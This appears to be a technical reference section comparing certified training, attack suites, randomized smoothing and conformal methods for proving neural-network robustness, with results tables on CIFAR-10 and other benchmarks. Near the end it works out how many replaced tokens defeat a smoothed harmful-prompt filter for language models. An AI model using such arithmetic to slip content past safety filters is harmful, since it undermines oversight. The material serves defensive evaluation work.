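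Adversarial training uses the loss at the point an attack finds, which is at most the worst-case loss. Certified training computes the loss from the verifier's lower bounds on the margins. Smaller margins mean a larger loss, so this loss is at least the worst-case loss. In the small model worked by hand earlier, treated as a two-class problem, the exact margin of 0.2 gives a worst-case loss of 0.60. The attack that stopped on the plateau gives 0.40, and the interval bound of −0.3 gives 0.85. With two classes, a positive margin corresponds to a loss below log 2, or 0.69, so the input is certified if training brings the loss computed from the interval bound below 0.69.

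A single weight is enough to show how the two kinds of training differ. Multiply the second ReLU in the small model by w, so that the margin becomes

m(x) = 0.2 + ReLU(x) − w · ReLU(x − 0.5).

For every w between 0 and 1, the lowest margin is 0.2. It occurs where the second ReLU is zero, so when training uses an attack that finds this point, the gradient with respect to w is zero. The interval bound is 0.2 − 0.5w, and training on that bound lowers w. Once w is below 0.4, the bound is positive and the verifier that needs the least compute certifies the input.

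The network's robustness at this input can now be proven, but it is no greater than before. The network has also lost its plateau, and with w = 0.3 the margin at x = 1 is now 1.05 instead of 0.7. If the plateau helped the network fit its data, the fit is now worse.

The same thing happens in large networks. When interval arithmetic passes ranges through a weighted sum, the width of the result is the sum of the incoming widths, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. Effects that cancel in the network therefore add up in the bound, so training on the bound discourages large weights and computations that rely on cancellation. This is why researchers describe it as regularisation, a constraint that keeps a model simpler than its data alone would make it.

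De Palma's typical schedule for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 makes 160 passes through the training images. The first pass uses the ordinary loss, and the next phase raises ε gradually from zero to its target over 80 passes. After training, an attack and quickly computed bounds settle the easy test images, and branch and bound runs for up to ten minutes on each of the others. Training took about four and a half hours on one graphics processor, and he estimates that verifying the 10,000 test images takes about 30 hours, or 11 seconds per image. The semidefinite verifier that Maleki and Adibi ran on a much smaller network needed hours per image.

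### Why a cheap bound can train better than a tight one

Training with a tighter bound does not give higher certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, even though a tighter bound exaggerates the worst-case loss less. Among the published results that De Palma compiled at ε = 2/255, pure interval training reaches a certified accuracy of 56.18%, while CROWN-IBP, which adds tighter linear bounds, reaches 53.97%. At 8/255 the figures are 34.97% and 32.59%.

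*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) cites Jovanović and colleagues' explanation that training moves the weights in small steps and relies on the loss changing only slightly at each step, but the loss from a tighter relaxation can jump. The small model has such a jump. A common rule for fast linear relaxations sets the slope α to 1 if a ReLU's input range extends further above zero than below it, and to 0 otherwise. The first ReLU's range is [−1, 1], on the boundary between the two choices. A shift of 0.001 in that range can move the relaxation's bound from about −0.3 to about −0.8, while the interval bound changes by at most 0.001.

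Melis and colleagues also cite Mao and colleagues, who found that a network's interval bounds become tight when it is trained on them, but not otherwise.

The advantage of bounds that take little compute is less general than these accounts suggest. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the order reverses, with CROWN-IBP certifying 22.14% at ε = 1/255 and interval training 19.82%, both in the same benchmark study. De Palma also points to recent work that attributes greater representational power to networks trained with tighter relaxations and tries to smooth away the optimisation problems.

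### From pure bounds to mixtures

*Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2018) trained networks on the dual of a linear relaxation, the method behind the LPD networks in the 2019 experiment. The computation required grew with the square of the number of hidden units. Gowal and colleagues instead used interval bounds, which took little enough computation to be used on larger networks. Both methods train entirely on an upper bound, which regularises networks so heavily that they lose accuracy on ordinary inputs. For this reason, the methods now serve mainly as points of comparison.

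Later methods mix the bound with an attack. One of them, CC-IBP, computes the loss from a blended margin,

(1 − λ) · (margin under attack) + λ · (interval bound),

so that λ = 0 is adversarial training and λ = 1 is pure interval training. De Palma sets λ to 0.01 at ε = 2/255 and to 0.5 at ε = 8/255. At the smaller budget, then, a 1% share of the interval bound is enough to keep the network verifiable. A related method, SABR, computes interval bounds over a small box around the attack's result instead of over the whole budget. The blended loss is no longer an upper bound, so a low value proves nothing. The guarantee comes only from the sound verifier that checks the finished network.

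Another method, IBP-R, illustrates the drawback of regularisation. It adds a penalty to adversarial training for each ReLU whose input range [l, u] crosses zero, in proportion to u times the size of l. The triangle relaxation of that ReLU has an area of half this product, so reducing the penalty tightens the relaxation. The penalty reaches zero when the ReLU is always on or always off. Such a ReLU is easy to verify because it is linear over its input range, but a network needs nonlinearity to separate its classes.

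Melis and colleagues varied the equivalent of λ on TinyImageNet. As they reduced it, accuracy on ordinary and attacked images rose, while certified accuracy rose at first and then fell sharply. With too much regularisation, the network misclassifies images that could otherwise have been certified, and with too little, the verifier can't certify images that the network classifies correctly. De Palma found a similar peak at ε = 2/255 when he varied another training setting. The peak came at a more accurate network under branch and bound than under verifiers that use less compute. A loose verifier can therefore lower the accuracy even of models that pass, because developers have to regularise them more.

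### Learning from a robust teacher

The newest methods add distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher network. The teacher has the same architecture as the student but is trained only adversarially, so it is accurate and hard to attack but nearly impossible to verify.

De Palma's CC-Dist trains the student to match the teacher's features, the values entering the last layer. Melis and colleagues' AD-CERT instead trains the student to give an attacked image the same class probabilities that the teacher gives the clean image, and adds an interval loss for verifiability. Matching the probabilities gives each margin a finite target. If the teacher assigns 90% to "cat" and 5% to "dog", the target margin between them is log(0.90/0.05), or about 2.9. In ordinary adversarial training, the loss always falls as the margin grows. Melis and colleagues suggest that this may make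 it a harsher objective.

The table gives published results on CIFAR-10 as Melis and colleagues compile them.

| Method | Standard accuracy, ε = 2/255 | Certified accuracy, ε = 2/255 | Standard accuracy, ε = 8/255 | Certified accuracy, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval training | 67.49% | 55.99% | 48.51% | 35.28% |
| MTL-IBP (mixture) | 78.82% | 64.41% | 54.28% | 35.41% |
| CC-Dist | 81.55% | 64.60% | 55.13% | 35.52% |
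| AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| SortNet | 67.72% | 56.94% | 54.84% | 40.39% |

The highest certified accuracies in this comparison are 65.08% at 2/255 and 40.39% at 8/255. The 8/255 result comes from SortNet, a 2022 method that does not use a ReLU network. Its architecture guarantees that no score changes by more than the largest change to any input value, so a margin above 2ε proves safety without a search. De Palma notes that additional generated training data improves the 8/255 result further.

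Mixtures and distillation have added about 9 points of certified accuracy over interval training at a perturbation budget of 2/255, but less than 1 point at 8/255. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limitations at the larger budget.

The small differences between the top methods mean little. Over six training runs at 8/255, CC-Dist averaged 35.05%, with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.5 points, so AD-CERT's lead of 0.32 points could be chance. When Melis and colleagues retrained CC-Dist at 2/255 with their own teacher and software, it certified 59.80% instead of 64.60%. De Palma also says he tuned his settings on the evaluation images, as is common in this field. The certificates for those images remain valid, but the certified share would probably be somewhat lower on new images, so a certifier should measure it on images the developer has not seen.

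The certified rate also depends on which images are tested. On a reduced version of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, CC-Dist certifies 13.96% of all 50,000 validation images but only 5.6% of the first 500. A random sample of 500 would rarely differ this much from the full set, so an auditor who verifies only part of a test set should draw that part at random.

### The 38 points between proof and attack

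RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks networks by how many inputs they classify correctly under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. In April 2026 its leading CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255 had a robust accuracy of 73.71% and a standard accuracy of 93.68%. CC-Dist's certified accuracy at the same ε is 38 points below that robust accuracy, and AD-CERT's is lower by nearly the same amount. Loose bounds do not explain the whole difference.

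The leading network is a 94-layer WideResNet trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. The certified networks have seven layers and were trained on 50,000 images. Both distillation studies attacked their teachers as well as their students, and their results make it possible to divide the difference into steps.

| Source of the difference at ε = 8/255 | CC-Dist | AD-CERT |
|---|---|---|
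| Size, data and training recipe (leader to teacher, both under attack) | 32.1 points | 31.7 points |
| Training for verifiability (teacher to student, both under attack) | 4.8 points | 5.3 points |
| Undecided inputs (student under attack to student proven) | 1.3 points | 0.9 points |
| Total | 38.2 points | 37.9 points |

Only about 1 point is strictly a verification gap. Loose bounds indirectly account for more, because they are the reason to train for verifiability at all. At this budget, De Palma's verifier did not prove the teacher robust on any of the first 500 test images. Loose bounds may also account for some of the 32 points, if developers use small networks because large ones are too hard to verify, but these results don't establish how many.

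Larger networks have not helped so far. When De Palma tried a bigger and more robust teacher on TinyImageNet, the student's certified accuracy fell from 27.40% to 26.09%. Some adversarially trained networks can be proven robust on some inputs. De Palma's usual teacher on that dataset had a certified accuracy of 17.4% on the first 500 images. Melis and colleagues reported a certified accuracy of approximately zero for theirs, but they tested only ten images.

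The larger loss from making a network verifiable is in accuracy on ordinary inputs. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), robust CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255 are 4.8 to 7.8 points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same architecture. In the two distillation studies, making the network verifiable lowers accuracy by another 20 to 23 points at 8/255, and by 7 to 9 points at 2/255. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, AD-CERT loses less than 1 point and certifies 98.53% of images at ε = 0.1, while 98.55% survive attack. Requiring a minimum proven accuracy therefore sacrifices little ordinary accuracy on digits and a tolerable amount on small photographs at 2/255. At 8/255 the requirement is close to unusable, because it favours classifiers that mislabel almost half of all unaltered images.

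With a 60% requirement at 2/255, AD-CERT passes on its proof alone. At 8/255 every network in the table fails, and so would the leaderboard's network unless someone could prove it robust on enough inputs, which current verifiers cannot do. If the institution lowered the requirement to 35%, it would accept AD-CERT, which attacks have already shown to be robust on at most 36.69% of inputs, and reject a network that withstands attacks on 73.71%. The rejected network may be far more robust, but this is unproven, and a certifier who considers only the lower bound would ignore the possibility.

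### A network that suits its verifier

A sound verifier's proofs hold however the developer trained the network, so certified training for that verifier can't produce a network that it wrongly certifies as robust. If another verifier can't reproduce a proof, it returns "unknown", which doesn't contradict the proof.

Training also uses a different verifier from the final check. Melis and colleagues train with interval bounds and verify with α,β-CROWN. Under AutoAttack, which uses neither, AD-CERT still classifies 68.39% of inputs correctly at 2/255, consistent with the 65.08% proven safe.

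The objection is right about how to interpret a rise in certified accuracy. AD-CERT's teacher withstands AutoAttack on 72.41% of inputs at 2/255, 4 percentage points more than the student. Certified training has raised the share of inputs proven robust from almost nothing to 65%, while probably making the network slightly easier to break. That rise means robustness can be proven on more inputs, even if a vendor presents it as a gain in robustness itself.

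A network also scores worse under a verifier that does not match its training. The remedy is to accept a proof from any sound verifier. Each input needs only one proof, so an auditor can run several verifiers and count every input that at least one certifies, as in Maleki and Adibi's cascade. An institution that prescribes a single verifier will favour developers who train for it.

A bug in the verifier is a more serious problem. Training optimizes the bound, so it could produce a network whose positive margins come from the bug. A second, independently written verifier that played no part in training would help catch this. So would attacking the certified inputs, since one successful attack would prove the verifier unsound.

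## The case for attack tests and statistical guarantees

The CIFAR-10 network that leads the RobustBench leaderboard withstands attack on 73.71% of test images, but current verifiers can prove very little about it. A certifier who accepts only proofs must reject it, along with nearly every other large model. The alternative is to accept evidence from running the model many times. The computation this requires grows with the time the model takes to give an answer, which is manageable even for large networks, while the computation for an exact proof can grow exponentially. The resulting evidence is weaker than a deterministic proof, and how much weaker varies greatly between methods.

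### What an attack suite measures

The standard attack suite is AutoAttack, introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020). It combines four attacks with fixed settings, so a tester can't weaken it by tuning it badly. Two are versions of PGD that begin with large steps and halve the step size when progress slows. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, searches at random, using the model's scores but not its gradients. The result is the share of test images on which all four attacks fail.

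The variety matters because an attack can fail for reasons unrelated to robustness. PGD usually follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, and this gradient shrinks towards zero as the model's probability for the correct class approaches 1. In a two-class problem with a margin of 20, that probability differs from 1 by about two billionths. 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to 1, so the gradient becomes exactly zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a network's scores by 1,000 would push most margins into this range without changing any predicted label.

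This happens in practice. For one CIFAR-10 network in Croce and Hein's evaluation, AutoAttack's PGD version with cross-entropy loss lowered accuracy only from 81.30% on unaltered images to 79.67%. The full suite lowered it to 40.22%. AutoAttack's other PGD version uses a loss that divides one difference between scores by another, so scaling the scores does not change it.

Croce and Hein ran the AutoAttack suite on 49 published networks that their developers had already tested. Accuracy under attack was lower than the published figure for 48 of them, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 and by more than 30 points for eight. Some networks that their developers had reported as robust on about a third of inputs were robust on almost none. For the one exception, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the published one, which came from PGD with 180 restarts.

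The large corrections were mostly in the weaker networks. For the ten CIFAR-10 networks that did best under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255, the published robust accuracy was at most 4.6 points too high. But networks with large corrections are less likely to rank in the top ten, so a certifier should not assume that the correction for a new defence will be as small.

There is also some direct evidence that AutoAttack's estimates can come close to the true robust accuracy. One of the MNIST networks had a proven robust accuracy of 93.32%. Its developers had reported 96.38% under attack, and AutoAttack lowered that to 93.96%, reducing the gap to the proven figure from about 3 points to 0.6. But, as with LPD-MLP-B in the 2019 results, the comparison was possible only because of certified training.

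### Attacks designed for one defence

A fixed suite is the same for every model, and developers know what is in it. A defence can therefore defeat the suite's four attacks, deliberately or by accident, and still be easy to break in some other way. An adaptive attack is one the tester designs for a particular defence, with full knowledge of how it works.

Some defences add randomness, so the model's output varies between runs and a gradient from a single run may point the wrong way. To test three such models, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradient computations at each step of their attacks. They left out the FAB attack because it stops so close to the boundary between classes that a little randomness can undo its result. Accuracy was below the published figure for all three models, and by more than 20 points for two of them. The largest drop was from 52.8% to 26.3%.

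*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) cites a 2019 checklist in which Carlini and colleagues advise testers to use adaptive attacks, apply a diverse set of attacks and check that each attack has converged. AutoAttack covers the last two items automatically, but testers have to design adaptive attacks by hand. Croce and Hein, who developed AutoAttack, recommend it only as a minimal test for new defences. RobustBench also allows for stronger attacks. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the leaderboard, which then covered more than 120 defences, lists each defence's accuracy under AutoAttack beside its best-known accuracy.

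Even the accuracy measured under the best known attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. If the requirement is 60% and the model classifies 73.71% of inputs correctly under that attack, it passes only on the assumption that no better attack would cause errors on another 14% of inputs.

### Why a failed search proves nothing by itself

Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026) prove in *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift* that, for any number of tries and any probability below 1, there is a model that violates the requirement but passes an attack test with at least that probability. In their proof, the permitted inputs are the numbers from 0 to 1, and the model fails on a fraction q of them. An attack that tries N points at random misses all the failures with probability (1 − q)^N. If q is one in 100 million, an attack with a million tries misses them 99% of the time.

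A small change to the model worked by hand at the start of this reference has the same effect. The original model's margin is 0.2 for every x between −1 and 0. Three more ReLUs can add a narrow dip at x = −0.5, where the margin falls to −0.2. The margin is negative over only one millionth of the permitted range, so a hundred thousand random tries all miss that part about nine times in ten. PGD does no better, because the slope is zero on both sides of the dip and doesn't indicate where it is.

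The published proof covers only attacks that draw their points independently, although the proposition is stated for adaptive attacks too. The claim is easy to repair for attacks that can only query the model. If the range is divided into a billion intervals and the dip is placed in one of them at random, every answer matches the safe model's until the attack queries that interval. A million queries therefore find the dip with probability at most one in a thousand. The repair does not work against an attacker who can read the weights, because the dip is visible in them. This is one reason to give testers full access to the model.

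Gokavarapu and colleagues say the missing premise is a covering assumption. A failed search is evidence of safety only if the set of failures has some minimum size or if the search provably covers all the inputs. The second condition is easy to meet for the hand-worked model without the dip. With ten evenly spaced test points, every permitted input is within 0.1 of a test point. The margin is at least 0.2 at all ten points and changes by at most 1 per unit of x, so it is at least 0.1 for every permitted input.

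The same grid for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 input values, would need 10^3072 points. Testing cannot cover that space, and real attack suites rely on the unproven assumption that failures are either common or easy to reach by following gradients.

### A vote under random noise

Randomized smoothing changes the classifier so that sampling can give a guarantee. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) starts with any classifier, called the base classifier. To label an input, one makes many copies, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value in each copy, and runs the base classifier on them. The smoothed classifier's answer is the label the base classifier is most likely to give a noisy copy.

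Suppose that the top label has a probability of at least p_A and every other label has a probability of at most p_B. The smoothed classifier then gives the same answer for every change whose ℓ2 size is below

R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)].

Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a share p of the standard normal distribution lies. Practitioners set p_B to 1 − p_A, which simplifies the radius to σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.5, a vote share of 90% gives a radius of 0.64 and a share of 99% gives 1.16.

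The proof asks how much damage an attacker could do. An attacker who changes the input by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. Many base classifiers would give the top label a share p_A in the original cloud. Of all of them, the one that loses the most votes when the cloud moves has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Its share after the move is

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ ),

which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A). Since this is the worst case, every other base classifier does at least as well.

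The argument does not involve layers, ReLUs or relaxations. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) note in *Position* that smoothing works with almost any architecture and requires changes only before the input layer and after the output layer. Cohen and colleagues certified a 50-layer network on full-resolution ImageNet photographs, which they say no other certified defence had managed at the time. Its certified accuracy was 49% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. An ℓ2 radius is not directly comparable with the per-pixel budgets above, and converting it to a per-pixel budget makes it much smaller.

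The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier. The base classifier may still change its label after a tiny perturbation, so a vendor who certifies the smoothed classifier but ships the base classifier to save time has no guarantee for the product. The smoothed classifier has to run the vote for every prediction, and Cohen and colleagues report that 100 noisy copies took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet photograph.

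With so few copies, the vote is sometimes too close to determine the label reliably, and the procedure abstains so that it rarely returns a wrong one. On ImageNet it abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can exploit this by pushing the vote towards a tie. An attack slightly inside the certified radius can't change the smoothed classifier's label, but it can make the system abstain much of the time. In applications where abstaining is dangerous, the certified radius overstates the protection.

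### The sampling ceiling

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the certifier estimates it. It guesses the top label from 100 noisy copies of the input, then uses 100,000 fresh copies to find a lower confidence limit on that label's share of the predictions. The failure probability α, which Cohen and colleagues set at 0.001, caps the chance that the procedure returns too large a radius.

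This limits the radius even when every vote agrees. If the true share is p, all n votes agree with probability p^n. Setting this probability equal to α gives the lower confidence limit, α^(1/n). For n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, the limit is 0.99993, and Φ⁻¹(0.99993) is about 3.81. The largest radius that can be certified with these settings is therefore about 3.8σ, even for a classifier that gives every input the same label and so can't be attacked.

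| Votes, all in agreement | Lower limit on p_A | Largest radius |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.99312 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999993 | 4.35σ |

The certified radius grows more and more slowly as votes are added. A radius of 4σ takes about 218,000 votes (Cohen and colleagues give a rounder figure of about 100,000), and 5σ takes about 24 million. Certifying one ImageNet photograph with 100,000 votes took 110 seconds on their hardware, so 24 million votes would take more than seven hours.

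The ceiling also helps check published results. Cohen and colleagues list a certified accuracy of 19% at a radius of 2.0 for a classifier with σ = 0.5. At their usual settings, the ceiling for that classifier is 1.91, so it could not have certified any image at 2.0. The result probably belongs to the classifier with σ = 1. The difference matters to a buyer because the σ = 0.5 classifier labels 57% of unaltered photographs correctly, while the σ = 1 classifier labels only 44% correctly.

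Raising the noise level σ is the easiest way to increase the largest budget for which the product could be certified. Those two accuracies show that it also makes the base classifier less accurate, because the classifier has to recognise photographs under heavier noise.

The failure probability α applies to each certificate separately. With α set to 0.001, a test on 500 images would produce at most 0.5 false certificates on average, which is small compared with the sampling error of a 500-image test. An attacker can't push the failure probability above α by choosing the input, because the bound holds for every input and the certifier draws the noise afterwards.

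Supporters of statistical evidence can also point out that deterministic tools make mistakes. In the 2025 verification competition, Kaulen and colleagues counted five incorrect results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, which settled 2,437 cases, and two for CORA, which settled 1,872. These rates, roughly two and one per thousand, are about the same as α. The comparison is loose, since a missing counterexample is a less serious fault than a false proof.

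### Tight for what is known

Cohen and colleagues proved that their radius R is tight, meaning that nobody can certify a larger radius from the vote shares alone. For any change larger than R, some base classifier has the same vote shares and makes the smoothed classifier change its label. The base classifier actually in use may be a different one, so the smoothed classifier may keep its label beyond R.

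A one-dimensional example shows the difference. Suppose the base classifier returns label A for every number between −2 and 2 and label B elsewhere, with σ = 1 and an input of 0. Label A then has a vote share of 95.45%, and the formula gives a radius of 1.69. But the smoothed classifier keeps returning label A until the input has moved by almost exactly 2, where half of the noise falls outside the interval. The formula gives a smaller radius because it must also hold for a classifier that has the same vote share but only one boundary, at a distance of 1.69. More votes would not close the 0.31 gap, because the calculation already uses the exact vote share.

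For a linear classifier, the formula gives the true distance to the boundary. Neural networks are not linear, so the formula can understate that distance for a smoothed network. This loss and the sampling ceiling together give the smoothed network its own verification gap. As with a relaxation, failure to certify a radius does not show that an attack exists.

### Guarantees about most inputs

Another family of methods leaves the classifier unchanged and makes a weaker claim. In *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) apply conformal inference to networks that label every pixel of an image. Conformal inference turns a random sample into a prediction interval with a known error rate. Such networks are difficult even for other statistical methods, because the chances of error add up across pixels. If each of the 262,144 pixels in a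 512 × 512 image had a guarantee with a 0.1% chance of error, the sum would far exceed 100% and the guarantee for the whole image would be meaningless.

In their method, the tester first chooses a distribution over the permitted changes. The method runs the network on about 4,000 random draws from this distribution and wraps the outputs in a convex region. It then draws 8,000 more inputs and measures how far, after scaling, each output lies outside the region. It sets aside the largest of these errors and enlarges the region by the second largest. If a pixel keeps its label throughout the enlarged region, the method counts that pixel as robust.

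The guarantee has two levels, coverage and confidence. Coverage is the probability that a new random draw from the same distribution has its output inside the region. Confidence is the probability that the calibration sample was good enough for that coverage to hold. With a coverage of 99.9%, the procedure goes wrong only if at most one of the m calibration draws landed in the worst 0.1% of cases. The chance of that is

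0.999^m + m · 0.001 · 0.999^(m−1).

For m = 8,000 this is 0.3%, which gives the 99.7% confidence that Hashemi and colleagues report. Their method took 5.6 minutes on average for a lung-scan network with 14.8 million parameters and 18.3 minutes for a street-scene network with 12.5 million. The time depends mainly on how fast the network runs and hardly at all on the size of the perturbation, whereas relaxations usually become looser as the perturbation grows.

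In *NNV3*, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) added a conformal mode to the verification tool NNV. They ran it on TinyYOLO, an object-detection network, with coverage and confidence both set to 99.9%. Each property required 9,230 calibration draws, the smallest number for which the formula above falls below 0.1%. They tried three of the benchmark's 72 properties, and the tool verified all three in about two minutes each. They call the experiment a feasibility demonstration.

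The tool reports these results as "UNSAT", the same word it uses for a proof. In the sound mode, this means that the region contains every possible output and no unsafe ones, but in the conformal mode the region may miss some possible outputs, as Tumlin and colleagues state. Kaulen and colleagues describe NNV's conformal method as offering "only probabilistic guarantees", though the competition's scoring rules have no separate category for them. An auditor who receives only the verdict can't tell whether the guarantee is sound or probabilistic.

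For a single yes-or-no property, simple random sampling works as well as the conformal method and is less complicated. If 6,905 random draws in a row are safe, we can say with 99.9% confidence that at most 0.1% of draws are unsafe. The conformal method is worth the extra work because it produces a region of outputs that a later stage of analysis can use.

### "Probably safe" when an attacker chooses

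A coverage of 99.9% applies to inputs drawn at random from the tester's distribution, but an attacker does not choose inputs at random. The unsafe 0.1% may contain an enormous number of inputs, and the attacker needs to find only one.

The difference can be extreme, even for a simple linear classifier. Suppose an image has 3,072 values, each of which can change by any amount from −1 to 1, where 1 is the full budget. The margin is 320 on the unaltered image and rises or falls by 1 for each unit of change in any value.

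Random changes mostly cancel out. If each of the 3,072 values moves by a random amount between −1 and 1, the total effect on the margin has a standard deviation of √(3,072/3) = 32. To change the label, the total would have to reach ten standard deviations, which happens less than once in ten million draws. A conformal test with 9,230 draws would almost certainly find no change that flips the label.

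The attacker moves every value in the harmful direction, and the effects add up to a maximum drop of 3,072, almost ten times the margin. Moving each value by slightly more than a tenth of the budget is enough to change the label. So although the classifier withstands more than 99.99999% of permitted changes, anyone who can compute a gradient can defeat it, and PGD would find the failure in one step.

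Smoothing handles the same case correctly, since its radius for a linear classifier is the true distance to the boundary if σ is large enough and there are enough votes. Both methods rely on random samples, but smoothing uses them to estimate a quantity that bounds the effect of every change within the radius, and its only uncertainty comes from noise that the certifier draws. The conformal guarantee averages over the changes, so it suits random faults, such as sensor noise, where nobody is choosing the input. As evidence of robustness against an attacker, it needs the same covering assumption as a failed search.

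### Language models

An attacker targets a language model by writing text, and the set of permitted changes to text is much harder to define than a range of pixel values. NNV3 does not yet support attention or autoregressive models (which produce text one piece at a time), so it does not work on the usual language models.

One workaround is to verify a small classifier that runs on a language model's output. Kaulen and colleagues describe a benchmark called safeNLP, which concerns chatbots that must admit they are machines when asked and must not give harmful medical advice. A language model called Sentence-BERT converts each sentence into a list of numbers, and a network with 128 hidden units sorts the result into two classes. The threat model is a 30-dimensional box around the lists for many reworded or misspelled versions of one sentence. For each of the benchmark's 1,080 cases, a verifier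 has 20 seconds to prove that the small network gives the same answer everywhere in the box.

A proof in safeNLP is deterministic, but it covers little of what an attacker could write. The embedding of a new rewording may fall outside the verified box, and the proof does not cover Sentence-BERT, the model that computes the embedding.

Smoothing can cover the whole system if the noise suits text. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* applies smoothing to language models that look for intrusions in network traffic. The noise can be random deletion, since Gaussian noise makes no sense for words. Suppose a filter classifies a prompt of 100 tokens (words or parts of words) by a vote over many copies, each of which keeps ten tokens at random and blanks out the rest. If an attacker replaces three tokens, 72.7% of the copies contain none of them and vote as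 before. The attacker can therefore shift the vote by at most 27.3 percentage points. If 80% of the copies called the original prompt harmful, at least 52.7% still do after the attack.

The guarantee covers only a few replaced tokens. An attacker who replaces seven can affect 53% of the copies, enough to overturn even a unanimous vote, and one who replaces 20 can affect more than 90%. Keeping fewer tokens in each copy would extend the guarantee to more replacements, but the filter would have to classify a prompt from even less of its text. The guarantee also applies only to the filter's label, so it does not show that the model's response is harmless.

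Sampling whole prompts takes the least computation and works for any model that a tester can query. If 6,905 prompts drawn from ordinary use all produce acceptable answers, the failure rate in such use is at most 0.1%, with 99.9% confidence. For a service that answers a million prompts a day, that bound still allows 1,000 failures a day, not counting any that attackers cause.

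## The case that even a tight proof does not establish security

Even if a verifier settled every test input, leaving no verification gap, the product could still be insecure. A robustness proof applies to a mathematical function, while the buyer gets a program that runs on particular hardware. The proof also covers only the input changes allowed by one budget in one norm, but an attacker can use any change that works. Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates, as researchers now present them, may provide more "security theater" than security.

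### The distance to the nearest change of label

Cullen and colleagues point out that a certified radius is only a bound on the distance to the nearest input that the model labels differently, although researchers often describe it as a safe distance to the nearest adversarial example. The two descriptions agree if the starting input is genuine and the model labels it correctly. Someone has checked both conditions on a test set, but a deployed model receives inputs that have no correct label attached and that an attacker may already have altered.

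A classifier might label negative numbers A and positive numbers B. A genuine input from class A at −0.3 then has a certified radius of 0.3, its distance from the boundary at zero. An attacker who can move it by 1 can turn it into 0.7, which gets the label B and a radius of 0.7. The manipulated input has a larger radius than the genuine one, so anyone who read the radius as a measure of trust would trust the manipulated input more.

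Cullen and colleagues give the example of a classifier that ignores its input. It always returns the same label, and that label always gets 75% of the votes under random noise. The smoothing formula therefore gives every input a certified radius of σ · Φ⁻¹(0.75), or about 0.67σ. With σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.34 for every photograph, including manipulated ones. But the classifier is right only 10% of the time on a test set with ten equally common classes.

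This classifier's certified accuracy would also be only 10%, so reporting that figure would show how poor the classifier is. But the example is a valid objection to reports that give the average radius, or the share of inputs with a certificate, without checking the labels, and to deployed systems that treat a certificate as a sign that an input is genuine.

Even there, the objection does not apply when the certified radius is larger than the distance an attacker can move an input. Suppose attackers can change an input by at most ε, and an input arrives with a certified radius larger than ε. Because distance is the same in both directions, the genuine input it came from lies within that radius, so the model gives both the same label. An attack may have taken place, but it didn't change the label. In the example with A and B, the manipulated input had a radius of 0.7 and the attacker could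 move by 1, so the certificate did not rule out the attack. Cullen and colleagues accept that the label stays constant against an attacker who stays within the assumed limit, though it may be wrong for other reasons. But no verifier can prove that attackers will stay within that limit.

They also argue that certificates can help an attacker. A certified radius gives a distance from an input within which no adversarial example exists, so an attacker can start searching at the edge of that region. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. Withholding certificates mainly hinders attackers who can only query the model, since anyone with the weights can compute the radius using a public verifier. Publishing the certified accuracy for a whole test set reveals much less, because it doesn't give the radius of any particular input.

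The absence of a certificate may reflect a loose verifier rather than the input, as with Grad-NN. Their claim that this absence is the only reliable, actionable information a certificate method may currently provide therefore goes too far.

### Changing the norm

A certificate in one norm gives some protection in another, but often much less than its radius suggests. If an attacker changes each of an image's d values by t, the image moves an ℓ2 (straight-line) distance of √d · t. An ℓ2 certificate of radius r therefore covers an equal change to every value only if that change is at most r/√d. Cullen and colleagues prove a general version, in which an ℓp radius is multiplied by d^(1/q − 1/p) when the attacker works in an ℓq norm with q larger than p.

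A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and the square root of 3,072 is about 55.4. An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 therefore guarantees robustness to changes in every value of only up to 0.5/55.4 = 0.0090, or 2.3 of the 255 steps between black and white. For the same radius, this limit is smaller for larger images.

| Image | Number of values | Per-value budget guaranteed by an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 | ℓ2 radius needed to guarantee 8/255 |
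|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digit, 28 × 28 | 784 | 4.6/255 | 0.88 |
| CIFAR-10 photograph, 32 × 32 in colour | 3,072 | 2.3/255 | 1.74 |
| Photograph, 224 × 224 in colour | 150,528 | 0.33/255 | 12.2 |

For the largest image, the guaranteed budget is less than one step. The ℓ2 certificate still covers one-step changes to at most 16,256 of the 150,528 values. Guaranteeing 8/255 for that image by smoothing with 100,000 votes would require a σ of at least 3.2, and no classifier could recognise much under noise about three times as large as the range from black to white.

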